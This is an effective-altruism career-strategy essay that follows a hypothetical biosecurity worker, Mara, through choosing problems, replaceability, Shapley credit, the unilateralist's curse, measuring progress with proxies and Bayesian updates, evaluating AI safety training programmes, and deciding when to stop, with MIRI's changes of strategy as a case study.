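People on the EA Forum have argued for years about when personal fit should outweigh the choice of problem. One side says AI is so much more dangerous than anything else that even most biologists who care about the long-run future should work on AI risk. They add that AI safety and governance need such a wide range of skills that few people would be badly suited to all of it. The other side accepts that AI is the larger risk, but says someone very well placed to reduce another risk may still do more good by working on that one. They also point out that humanity has to avoid a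 nuclear war or a pandemic in the meantime.

Whether to switch problems depends on how much more important the other problem is and how much more effective the person would be in their current field. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pandemics. If the problems were otherwise alike, a biologist who would be more than three times as effective in biosecurity should stay there. A senior virologist whom ministers already consult could plausibly meet that condition. If AI were a hundred times as important, hardly anyone should stay, because even the most productive people in the study above were only about a hundred times as productive as the least productive.

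But the comparison should also account for how many people already work on each problem. If AI also had six times as many people working on it, and both problems were equally tractable with logarithmic returns, an extra person of average fit would do twice as much good in biosecurity. People who say that all biologists should move to AI need to show that an extra person would still do far more good there after this adjustment.

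Young people lose less by switching because they have less expertise. Mara would also lose less than a virologist, since statistics is useful in both fields. She could look for work where the problems overlap, such as measuring how much AI models help people with dangerous biology.

### Who would do the job otherwise

A person who takes a job usually prevents somebody else from taking it. Suppose an applicant would produce 1.0 in an advertised post and the runner-up would produce 0.8. Whoever doesn't get the post will work elsewhere, where the applicant would produce 0.6 and the runner-up 0.5. (These figures are invented.)

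| Who gets the post | In the post | Elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The runner-up | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Hiring the applicant produces 0.1 more in total than hiring the runner-up. She would overestimate her impact if she claimed the whole 1.0. She would underestimate it if she compared the 0.2 by which she would outperform the runner-up with the 0.6 she could produce elsewhere, and she might withdraw as a result. That comparison ignores the 0.5 that the runner-up will produce elsewhere if the applicant takes the post. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this single-player thinking, in which people assume that nobody else will respond to what they do.

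The result depends heavily on the runner-up's other options. If the runner-up would produce only 0.3 elsewhere, the total if the applicant takes the post falls to 1.3, and she should leave it to the runner-up. She can't easily find this out, but she can ask the hiring manager how much better she would be than the next candidate and what the other candidates would probably do if they weren't hired.

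*Slot hiring vs bar hiring* distinguishes employers who fill a single slot from those who hire everybody who is good enough. If this employer would hire both people, the applicant displaces nobody and gains 0.4 (1.0 minus 0.6) by joining.

Someone hired from hundreds of applicants may be hard to replace, though many people assume they would be completely replaceable in such a job. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that this depends on how ability is distributed. If ability follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and second-best applicant shrinks from 0.54 standard deviations with ten applicants to 0.36 with a hundred and 0.29 with a thousand. If a few people are many times better than the rest, the best applicant may be far ahead of the second however many apply.

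Employers in effective altruism (EA) often report that they value their first-choice candidate far above their second. In one survey, the median respondent put the difference at $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. These are the employers' own guesses, and a sceptic on the EA Forum doubted that they would pick the same person if they ran the process again. If an employer's scores correlate 0.4 with performance, the gap of 0.36 standard deviations between the top two scores among a hundred applicants predicts a performance gap of only 0.14 standard deviations. An applicant who narrowly wins a post therefore has reason to doubt that she is much better than the runner-up.

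### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

The applicant can use the gain of 0.1 to decide whether to take the job, but it doesn't measure how much credit she deserves for the total of 1.5. If two people are both essential to a project worth 10, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 10, because the project would have failed if either had been missing. Those claims add up to 20, twice what the project achieved.

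Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoid this double counting. Each participant's value is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. In the project that needs two people, whoever joins second adds 10 and whoever joins first adds nothing, so each gets 5.

The same method works for the advertised post, with the employer as a third participant. For example, if the employer arrives first and the applicant second, the applicant adds 1.0. If she arrives before the employer, she adds the 0.6 she would produce elsewhere. Averaged over all six orders of arrival, the applicant adds 0.70, the runner-up 0.55 and the employer 0.25, for a total of 1.5.

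A funder dividing a prize might use those shares. But the applicant would be mistaken to choose the job because her Shapley value is 0.70, since taking it rather than working elsewhere gains only 0.1. Shapley values can even give credit for superfluous work. If either of two people could complete a project alone, each gets half the credit, although the second to join changes nothing. Mara should base her decision on counterfactual impact, including how other people would respond in the counterfactual.

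### Comparative advantage and community portfolios

When people can coordinate, the best job for someone may be one they are comparatively bad at. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of Carlie and Dave, who could each work in research or outreach.

| | Research | Outreach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

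If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, they should both do it and produce 11 units. But if each field needs only one person, the best total is 8, with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research. Dave is better at outreach than at research, and Carlie is better than Dave at both. He still has a comparative advantage in research because the pair lose only 3 units when he moves there from outreach, whereas they would lose 5 if Carlie did.

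This works only if people respond to each other. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research, even though her skills would be better used elsewhere. Todd and a colleague, Matt, used this reasoning when each was considering whether to run 80,000 Hours or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps, because they think about what they can supply and forget to ask what anyone needs. 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It recommends first ranking roles by how much a person would achieve in each if nobody else responded to their choice, and changing that ranking only with good evidence about other people's skills and plans.

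A community can also treat its members' work as a portfolio. In 80,000 Hours' version, people list the best opportunities open to the whole group, work out who should ideally do what, and then each do what moves the group towards that arrangement. For example, somebody with medical training who thinks AI is the larger risk might still work on pandemics because the group is short of biologists. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who became a biosecurity researcher, chose his work partly for this reason.

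This approach favours specialists. Anthropologists played a major part in fighting Ebola because they understood the burial practices that were spreading it, and a community where everyone had kept their options open would have had no anthropologists. 80,000 Hours admits that its earlier advice to build flexible career capital pushed people towards consulting and software engineering. But specialists depend on the rest of the community to cover other work, so someone with few contacts in a field should be slower to accept a role that suits them badly.

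### What organisations lack, and how crowded the entrances are

Todd told Qureshi in May that 80,000 Hours had surveyed organisations it considers impactful about their biggest shortages. Many named operations, which includes management, accounting and hiring. He said communications was another huge bottleneck, people were still greatly needed in policy and government, and more technical researchers would be useful too. He thinks pandemic prevention mainly needs people who can build companies and do engineering. He gave no figures for how many posts stay empty.

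Jobs can be hard to get despite these shortages. In interviews with people in AI safety this year, one organisation reported 670 applications for one post. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates who seemed qualified to advance immediately. Yet some posts stayed open for months, and one senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the applicants interviewed had responded to an earlier article about hiring problems, so they may have had worse experiences than usual.

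Employers can be short of staff and still reject nearly everyone. Some would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person, and a small organisation may not have enough managers to supervise another employee. AI-written applications inflate the totals, so a total of 670 is a poor guide to the competition a serious candidate faces.

Mara can estimate whether an application is worth her time. Suppose she is one of 20 strong candidates, which gives her a 5% chance of getting the job, and that getting it would gain 0.1 of a year's work in each of three years. That chance is worth 0.015 of a year's work, or about 30 hours, so she should spend ten hours on the first stage, but not a hundred. If she reached the final two, her chance would be much higher and a longer test would be worthwhile.

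### When one person can act for everyone

Some actions affect everybody but need only one person to take them. Publishing a way around DNA screening is an example. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want to serve the common good and judge such an action independently. If the action would be harmful, and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

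1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If five people each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 67%. With ten people it is 89%. The larger the group, the more the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

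The remedies all require people to give less weight to their own judgement. They can share their evidence and reasoning, though if the information is dangerous, sharing it may do the damage. They can demand a margin of safety. In one of the paper's models, each of two people should act only if their own estimate of the benefit is at least about half a standard deviation above zero, and each of four people should require a full standard deviation. They can also defer to a law, a vote, or a guess about how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they kept to the pause until a 1975 conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines.

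Deferring to the group will also prevent some good actions. In the table, each of five people has an independent 20% chance of misjudging any action, good or harmful.

| Rule | Chance a harmful action happens | Chance a good action happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone may act alone | 67% | over 99.9% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 94% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

A majority vote prevents most of the harm and blocks few good actions, while requiring everyone to agree lets one mistaken person block almost any action. But if the five people share the same misleading evidence, a vote protects them much less than the table shows.

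Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential, in which case some rashness would have helped correct this.

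That reply doesn't show that today's societies have the balance right. But there is a good case for deferring on decisions where a mistake could help someone start a pandemic, because such a mistake may be impossible to reverse, whereas a useful finding can usually be published later. Mara doesn't need anybody's permission to build a better influenza forecast, but if she found a serious gap in a supplier's screening, she should tell the supplier and the responsible agency before publishing anything, and ask whether others had already found it and kept quiet.

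### Working at a frontier AI company

People who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether to work for the companies that build the most capable models. Those in favor say that these companies' staff make important decisions about security, testing and release, and that some safety research needs access to models that outsiders can't use. They also argue that if cautious people refuse the jobs, less cautious people will take them. Shlegeris's scenario of ten worried employees at a careless company implies that even a few insiders could be valuable. Staff also gain skills and contacts, and can donate part of their high salaries.

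Opponents reply that good employees help a company move faster, even when they work on safety. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. A respected safety team can make a company look more responsible than it is. Employees may also find it harder to criticise an employer that provides their income, shares and friends.

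Managers can also overrule them. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI in May 2024, he said that the company had put products ahead of safety. Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, a loss few people would have accepted. OpenAI later dropped such terms.

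Both sides sometimes apply replaceability selectively. An employee might say somebody else would speed up the company's research anyway, while counting all of her safety work as her own contribution. If the next-best candidate would do 90% as much of each, she is responsible for only the remaining 10% of both the harm and the good. Opponents make the reverse mistake if they blame her for everything the company builds and assume anyone could have done her safety work.

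The case for joining is strongest when the job is to secure models against theft or find dangerous abilities before release, and the company would otherwise leave the post empty or hire someone less concerned about the risks. It is weakest when the job is to make models more capable. Regulators and independent testers need experts who don't depend on the companies for income, so outside work also has an advantage that is hard to replace. Before accepting a post testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, Mara should ask whether such tests have ever delayed a release and whether she could speak publicly if managers ignored her results.

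## Judging whether the work is making progress

Once Mara has started, she needs to find out whether her work is succeeding. A decade without a pandemic would be little evidence that it is, because such a decade is almost as likely if her work is useless. She can't observe a reduction in risk, so she has to rely on proxy indicators, which are observable things that stand in for it.

### Choosing what to measure

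Her theory of change is the best place to look for proxies, because each step specifies who must act differently. Similarly, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* calls a goal "intermediate" if it would help reduce extreme AI risk but is more specific and easier to act on directly than that overall aim.

If Mara begins with option A and spends her first year trying to improve the text of the DNA-screening bill, she could measure four kinds of things.

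| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | She meets staff from 20 legislators' offices | Whether she produced anything useful |
| Output | She publishes an estimate of how often a rule would flag harmless orders | Whether anyone will use it |
| Change in someone else's behaviour | Suppliers refuse disguised test orders | Whether attackers have another source |
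| Change in risk | An attack becomes less likely | Nothing, but nobody can observe it |

Evidence gets weaker towards the top of the table because more steps can still fail. In Mara's theory of change, the whole chain had a 4% chance of success. That would rise to only 5% with a sound draft, 10% with a sponsor's support, 25% if the bill became law, and 50% if suppliers then complied.

But the later steps are weaker evidence about Mara's own contribution, because the law might have passed without her. They also take longer. A good compromise is to pick the latest step that could plausibly happen within a year, then look for signs that she caused it, such as a bill that includes a paragraph she wrote.

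Measures also tend to become less reliable once people aim at them. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a funder judges a training programme like option C by how many graduates find jobs in biosecurity. The programme raises some applicants' chances of finding one from 80% to 90%, and others' from 10% to 40%. By admitting only the first group, it could advertise a 90% success rate, but each place would do three times as much good if it went to someone in the second.

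The same thing can happen with test orders. A supplier that knows which sequences the testers use can block those and little else, so testers should keep changing them. Mara can even fool herself. If she counts meetings, she will be tempted to arrange them with people who already agree with her.

### Updating on a missed milestone

Mara thinks there is a 60% chance that option A is viable, meaning that legislators would use technical help from someone like her. Her milestone for the first year is that a sponsor adopts one of her changes. She thinks she would miss it half the time if the plan were viable and 90% of the time if it weren't. If she misses it, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the plan is viable:

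(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.45

A second, independent miss would lower her estimate from 45% to 32%. But if a viable plan would miss the milestone 80% of the time, one miss would lower her estimate only from 60% to 57%, because she would have expected a miss whether or not the plan was viable. The table compares four possible milestones, using invented probabilities.

| First-year milestone | Chance of meeting it if A is viable | Chance if A isn't viable | Estimate after meeting it | Estimate after missing it |
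| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She sends her analysis to 20 offices | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| A sponsor's staff ask for her advice | 90% | 70% | 66% | 33% |
| A sponsor adopts one of her changes | 50% | 10% | 88% | 45% |
| The bill becomes law | 20% | 10% | 75% | 57% |

The first milestone is useless as evidence because it depends only on whether she sends some emails. Missing an easy milestone like the second would be more informative than meeting it, and the reverse is true of a hard one like the third, so she could use both.

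She should write the probabilities down before the year begins. After a miss, she could easily persuade herself that even a viable plan would have failed 80% of the time, and so keep her estimate at 57% when it should be 45%. She also has to ask whether two misses are really independent. If a deadlocked committee caused both, the second tells her little that she didn't learn from the first. (What she should do when her estimate gets low is a question for the next section.)

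### Programmes that bring people into AI safety

People who run AI safety training programmes could measure their results fairly well, because they know who applied, whom they rejected and often what happened to them. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 such programmes. None had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on. The training programme ML4Good published its own assessment after reading the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

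Response rates matter because people who are doing well may be more likely to reply. Suppose 46% of graduates answer a survey and 80% of those work in the field. The true share of graduates working in the field could be from 37%, if none of the non-respondents do, to 91%, if all of them do.

Even a survey that every graduate answered wouldn't show what they would have done without the programme. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety researchers, surveyed its alumni in late 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS cautions that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add something to the field, but a stronger CV may only help someone get a position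 that would otherwise have gone to another qualified applicant.

Individual stories can be more convincing because someone can check the details. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research would definitely not exist without MATS, where he developed its agenda and found its first staff. But he also credits personal grants, encouragement from other researchers and Apollo's first donors, so MATS was only partly responsible.

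Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programmes and has surveyed people about what influenced their careers. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, over 60% of them cited a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their path. Bergal herself reports that 60% of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey listed among their top four influences a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

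A striking number of respondents named a programme, even though the question was open and they could have named a partner or their own curiosity. But Bergal warns that the sample was unsystematic, that some respondents came through the programmes, and that a survey from their funder may have put those programmes in people's minds. The responses also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

A bigger problem is that the survey went to people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it doesn't show how many others attended the same programmes and did something else, or how many respondents would have found another way into this work. A high response rate can't fix this. For the 2020 version, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and 217 replied, but it had chosen them because it or its advisers thought their careers were especially promising.

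80,000 Hours makes the missing comparison explicit when it estimates BlueDot's impact. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each person only about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the 10% is an assumption. If the true figure were 1%, BlueDot would be responsible for about ten careers, and if it were 50%, for about 330.

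Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place on a programme with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, since selectors can't reliably tell applicants near the cutoff apart. Researchers could check public profiles 18 months later to see what share of each group were working on AI safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 40% to 55%, they would need about 170 people in each group, so several programmes would probably have to combine their data.

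This design would measure the effect on applicants near the cutoff. An ML4Good organiser objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and a comparison near the cutoff can't settle which matters more, but it would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

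Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, objected for different reasons to a suggestion that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. He thinks that AGI may be only a few years away, that results would take 6 to 18 months, and that mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they teach. These are reasonable grounds for not randomising, but they don't apply to studying past applicants, which wouldn't disrupt anyone's training. The organisers would need consent or another lawful basis for using the data.

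Even programmes that change people's lives can be tested in randomised trials. Malengo, which helps Ugandan students go to university in Germany, has reported early results from one. 89% of its students answered its September 2025 survey (Malengo, 2025).

### A study that found no effect

James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh used a comparison group in *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024). They surveyed people who attended an effective altruism conference in Australia, once before it and again six months later, and asked people who hadn't attended the same questions. On 20 measures of attitudes and behaviour, they found only one significant difference, in donations, and they thought it was probably spurious because some people in the comparison group gave once a year.

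The null result is only weak evidence that the conference achieved nothing. Only 78 people completed both surveys, and the groups differed from the start: attendees already had about 13 friends in the community on average, compared with 5 for the others. One commenter calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a fifth of attendees moving up one level on a scale. If someone initially thought an effect of that size was 50% likely, a null result should lower their estimate to about 45%. With 200 people in each group, the chance of detecting the effect would have been 80%, and a null result would have lowered the estimate to about 17%.

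The conference's backers replied that they mainly wanted a few people to find better jobs or collaborators, which the survey was unlikely to detect. That may be true, but then they should say in advance how many such changes they expect, because otherwise no result could count against the conference.

The measures could also miss increases in a person's impact. One commenter had already been donating half their income and helping to run a local group before they moved into biosecurity, where they thought they had much more impact. A survey question about how many events they attended would have missed most of that improvement.

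### Testing pandemic preparedness

In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both then suffered very badly from Covid-19, and in early comparisons, countries with higher scores had often reported more deaths.

Those comparisons were misleading, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, and found that higher scores went with lower mortality. So the index contained useful information, but not enough to predict how a particular government would act. It mostly recorded whether countries had plans, laboratories and trained staff, which a country can have and still use badly.

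An exercise comes closer to testing behaviour. In 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe one. Three years later, the index ranked the country second in the world. If Mara chose option B, she could run a similar test by giving health officials a simulated forecast and asking what they would order, close or postpone. The test would be imperfect because officials would know it wasn't real, but it could reveal that nobody had the authority to act.

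### Near misses and quiet years

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so people can learn from them sooner. Suppose a nuclear warning system has averaged four serious false alarms a year, and a reform has either halved that rate or done nothing. Over the next five years, the expected number of alarms is 10 if the reform worked and 20 if it didn't. If alarms happen independently, exactly 10 alarms are about 22 times as likely if the reform worked. An observer who began with even odds should become about 96% confident that it did, whereas a decade without a nuclear war would hardly have changed their mind.

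Observers who agree about everything that happened in past false alarms would still have to estimate how often one leads to war. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One observer may conclude that people catch such errors, and another that avoiding war depended on one man's judgement. If the first thinks that 1 in 100 such alarms would lead to war and the second thinks 1 in 5, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 20.

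Repeated near misses can also make a danger seem normal. Insulating foam came off the space shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had usable images. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing and all seven astronauts died.

Counts of near misses also depend on how willing people are to report them. If a laboratory stops punishing staff who admit to accidents, reports may rise even as the laboratory becomes safer. If suppliers block more dangerous orders after a screening law passes, the cause may be more attackers or better screening. Disguised test orders can help distinguish these explanations, because the testers know how many they sent.

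### Outside review

Mara will find it hard to judge her own work fairly, so she should ask someone else to look at it. AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, commissioned an outside firm to assess it and published the assessment in full. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin focused on how many new researchers the camp produced. They tentatively concluded that funding it was slightly better than funding a typical AI safety project, but said this depended heavily on the reader's views about AI safety. They also disclosed that the firm's directors were former participants, and that the directors and the camp's organisers had been able to comment on a draft.

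Kidd points out that the camp needed an outside assessment partly because it had struggled to raise money. He says Coefficient Giving has examined MATS in detail but not published the results. He also says reviewers without expertise in AI safety could easily choose misleading proxies. Expertise matters, but a funder that has already backed a programme may be slow to see its faults, and nobody else can check an unpublished review.

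Mara can get much of the benefit without spending much time or money. Before she sees any results, she could give a reviewer her milestones and probabilities, and let the reviewer decide whether she has met them. The reviewer should also talk to people who ignored her advice, and should ask whether her work did any harm as well as whether it helped. Bergal accepts that programmes can misrepresent ideas, put off potential allies or give influence to people who make the field worse. A count of graduates with jobs would miss all of these harms.

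### Forecasting and calibration

All of this relies on probabilities that Mara has made up, so she needs to know how good she is at estimating them. A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 50% to every question scores 0.25. An overconfident forecaster who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time also averages 0.25. They would have averaged 0.21 if they had said 70%.

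Training seems to help people forecast more accurately. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies and found that less than an hour of training improved people's accuracy by 6 to 11%. Among other things, the training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. But most of the questions concerned politics and economics and had answers within months, so these results don't show that the same people could estimate the risk of a pandemic this century.

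Comparing results with earlier forecasts also shows why a forecast was wrong. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that a grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents to have their children vaccinated, was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected. The charity had become more efficient and spread its fixed costs over more people, but the Nigerian currency had also lost value, so each dollar bought more. The currency's fall was luck, and GiveWell shouldn't count on it when making similar grants.

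Mara could make a few small forecasts every week, such as whether an office will reply by Friday or how many suppliers will join a trial. She needs many of them, because even if she is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from about 29 to 41 of 50 forecasts made at 70% could easily come true. She would need far more for rare events. If events she calls 1% likely really happen 3% of the time, there is still about a one-in-five chance that at most one of 100 such forecasts would come true, which would give her no reason to suspect a problem. She can therefore learn to trust her estimates of whether a sponsor will listen, but she will never have enough evidence to check her estimate that a pandemic is 1% likely.

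## Deciding whether to persist, change course or stop after a failure

Suppose Mara spends a year on option A and no sponsor adopts any of her changes to the DNA-screening bill. By her figures, the chance that the plan is viable falls from 60% to 45%. That update assumes she did the work competently and nothing important changed during the year, so she should first find out why she failed.

### Finding the cause

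| Cause | What Mara might learn | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad luck | The senator who wanted her change fell ill before the committee met | Try the same plan again |
| Poor execution | Her analysis arrived after staff had settled the text | Do the work better, or let someone else do it |
| False assumption | These staff never take drafting help from outsiders | Find another way to complete that step |
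| Changed world | A new federal policy already does what she proposed | Estimate the plan's value again from the start |
| Mistaken goal | Attackers no longer need the kind of order that the bill covers | Choose a different goal |

If her analysis arrived late, she would have missed the milestone whether or not the plan was viable, so the miss is almost no evidence about viability and her estimate should stay near 60%. But if she were late again the next year, she would have to consider whether she is suited to this work, because a plan that is viable for somebody else could still be worth little if she carries it out.

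Bad luck is the easiest explanation to accept, because nearly every failure involves some. Mara can check it by asking how others did with similar work. If ten other experts offered the same staff similar help and none of them got a change adopted either, luck is a poor explanation.

A mistaken goal is harder to notice, because the work may be going well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, which meant that meeting the original milestones would have brought the danger closer. Around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe.

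### When to switch

Suppose that option A would remove 2 ppm of risk if it is viable and nothing if it isn't. Option B is worth 1 ppm, but Mara would lose 0.2 ppm while she looked for a post and learned the job, which leaves 0.8 ppm. If *p* is the chance that A is viable, she should continue as long as

2*p* > 0.8, or *p* > 40%

After one miss, *p* is 45% and A is worth 0.9 ppm, so she continues. After two, *p* is 32% and A is worth about 0.64 ppm, so she switches.

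This calculation leaves out the years she has already spent because she can't get them back, but what she gained in those years still counts. If staff have come to trust her, a viable A may now be worth more than 2 ppm. A project that has taken four years and needs one more month may be worth finishing, even if she would never have started it had she known how long it would take.

The simple rule leaves out what she could learn by waiting. If she stays for a third year after two misses, there is a 23% chance that a sponsor adopts one of her changes. Her estimate would then rise to 70%, making A worth 1.4 ppm. Otherwise it would fall to 20%, and she would switch a year late. If the delay would reduce the value of switching from 0.8 to 0.7 ppm, staying for the third year is worth

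0.23 × 1.4 + 0.77 × 0.7 = 0.86 ppm

This is more than the 0.8 ppm she would get by leaving at once, so she should stay. If the delay would reduce the value of switching to 0.6 ppm, staying is worth only 0.78 ppm and she should leave. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when it reduces the value of switching only slightly and the next year's result could change her decision.

She may also be able to leave and still have the chance to return. If she took the forecasting job and spent a day a month in touch with the bill's sponsors, she could return if their needs changed. She would then lose less by leaving than the figures above imply.

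### Persisting too long and giving up too early

People may find it hard to ignore what they have already spent. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students role-play making a company's investment decisions. He varied whether the student was responsible for an earlier investment and whether that investment had turned out well or badly. Students committed the most money to the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had failed. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and one explanation is that people want to prove they were right in the first place.

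Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's database of replications lists one mixed result and one failure in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The failure was *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), in which 365 participants showed no sign of escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result.

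The effect may be real, but it is less reliable than its fame suggests, and nobody should assume that a person who persists is being irrational. All of this evidence also comes from people making decisions with imaginary money. Someone who has told their friends, funders and family that a plan will work has more reason to defend it than those participants did, but also more to lose if they are wrong. Mara can guard against escalation with little effort by showing her evidence to someone who had no part in choosing option A and asking for their estimate. If they say 25% and she says 50%, she should find out why before she commits another year.

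People can also give up too early, especially in slow work. Suppose Mara had used only her hardest milestone, the bill becoming law. She thought this had a 20% chance in any given year if her plan was viable and a 10% chance if it wasn't. If the years are independent, two years without a law should lower her estimate that the plan is viable only from 60% to 54%, and it would take seven to bring it below 40%. If she quit after two years, she would be abandoning a plan she should still think is more likely than not to be viable, but waiting for seven might waste most of a decade. An earlier milestone, such as the adoption of one of her changes, helps her avoid both mistakes.

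### Setting a stopping rule in advance

A stopping rule is a decision made in advance about which results will end the work. Mara might write, "If no sponsor has adopted one of my changes by the end of the second year, I will apply for forecasting posts." The rule needs a date and an event that someone else could check, because a condition such as "if the campaign seems to have stalled" would leave her free to decide that it hadn't.

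Someone who drops a plan after two misses in a row will sometimes be wrong. If a viable plan has a 50% chance of a miss each year, it has a 25% chance of missing twice in a row, so they would abandon one good plan in four. If a plan that isn't viable has a 10% chance of success each year, it has a 19% chance of at least one success in two years, which would keep them at it for longer. If they waited for three misses instead, they would abandon only one good plan in eight, but they would spend an extra year on most of the bad ones, and the chance of a misleading success would rise to 27%. Stopping after two misses is the better rule for someone with a good alternative.

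She needs a separate rule for harm, with no waiting period. If her published analysis turned out to show which dangerous orders get past screening, she should stop publishing that day, even if the bill was progressing well.

Running out of money can force people to stop when they would not have chosen to. Mara's savings will last one year, so unless she finds a salary or a grant, she will have to stop before the second milestone, whatever her estimate is. She should know this before she picks a two-year test.

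She should be able to override the rule, because something she never considered may happen. But she could always find some reason to override it, so it is safer if her outside reviewer has to agree.

### How MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI has changed course repeatedly and published many of its reasons. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, which is theoretical research on how a highly capable agent would reason and make decisions. It also tried to help other groups start work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. In 2017 it put most of its effort into new research directions that involved more engineering.

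MIRI passed the last of its fundraising targets in December 2017 (MIRI 2017). Three years later Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and started moving into communications and governance in 2023. In early 2024 it published its new strategy, which aims mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

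MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, because progress had been slow and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. That is a sound reason to switch to policy work, since a plan only has to be better than the available alternatives.

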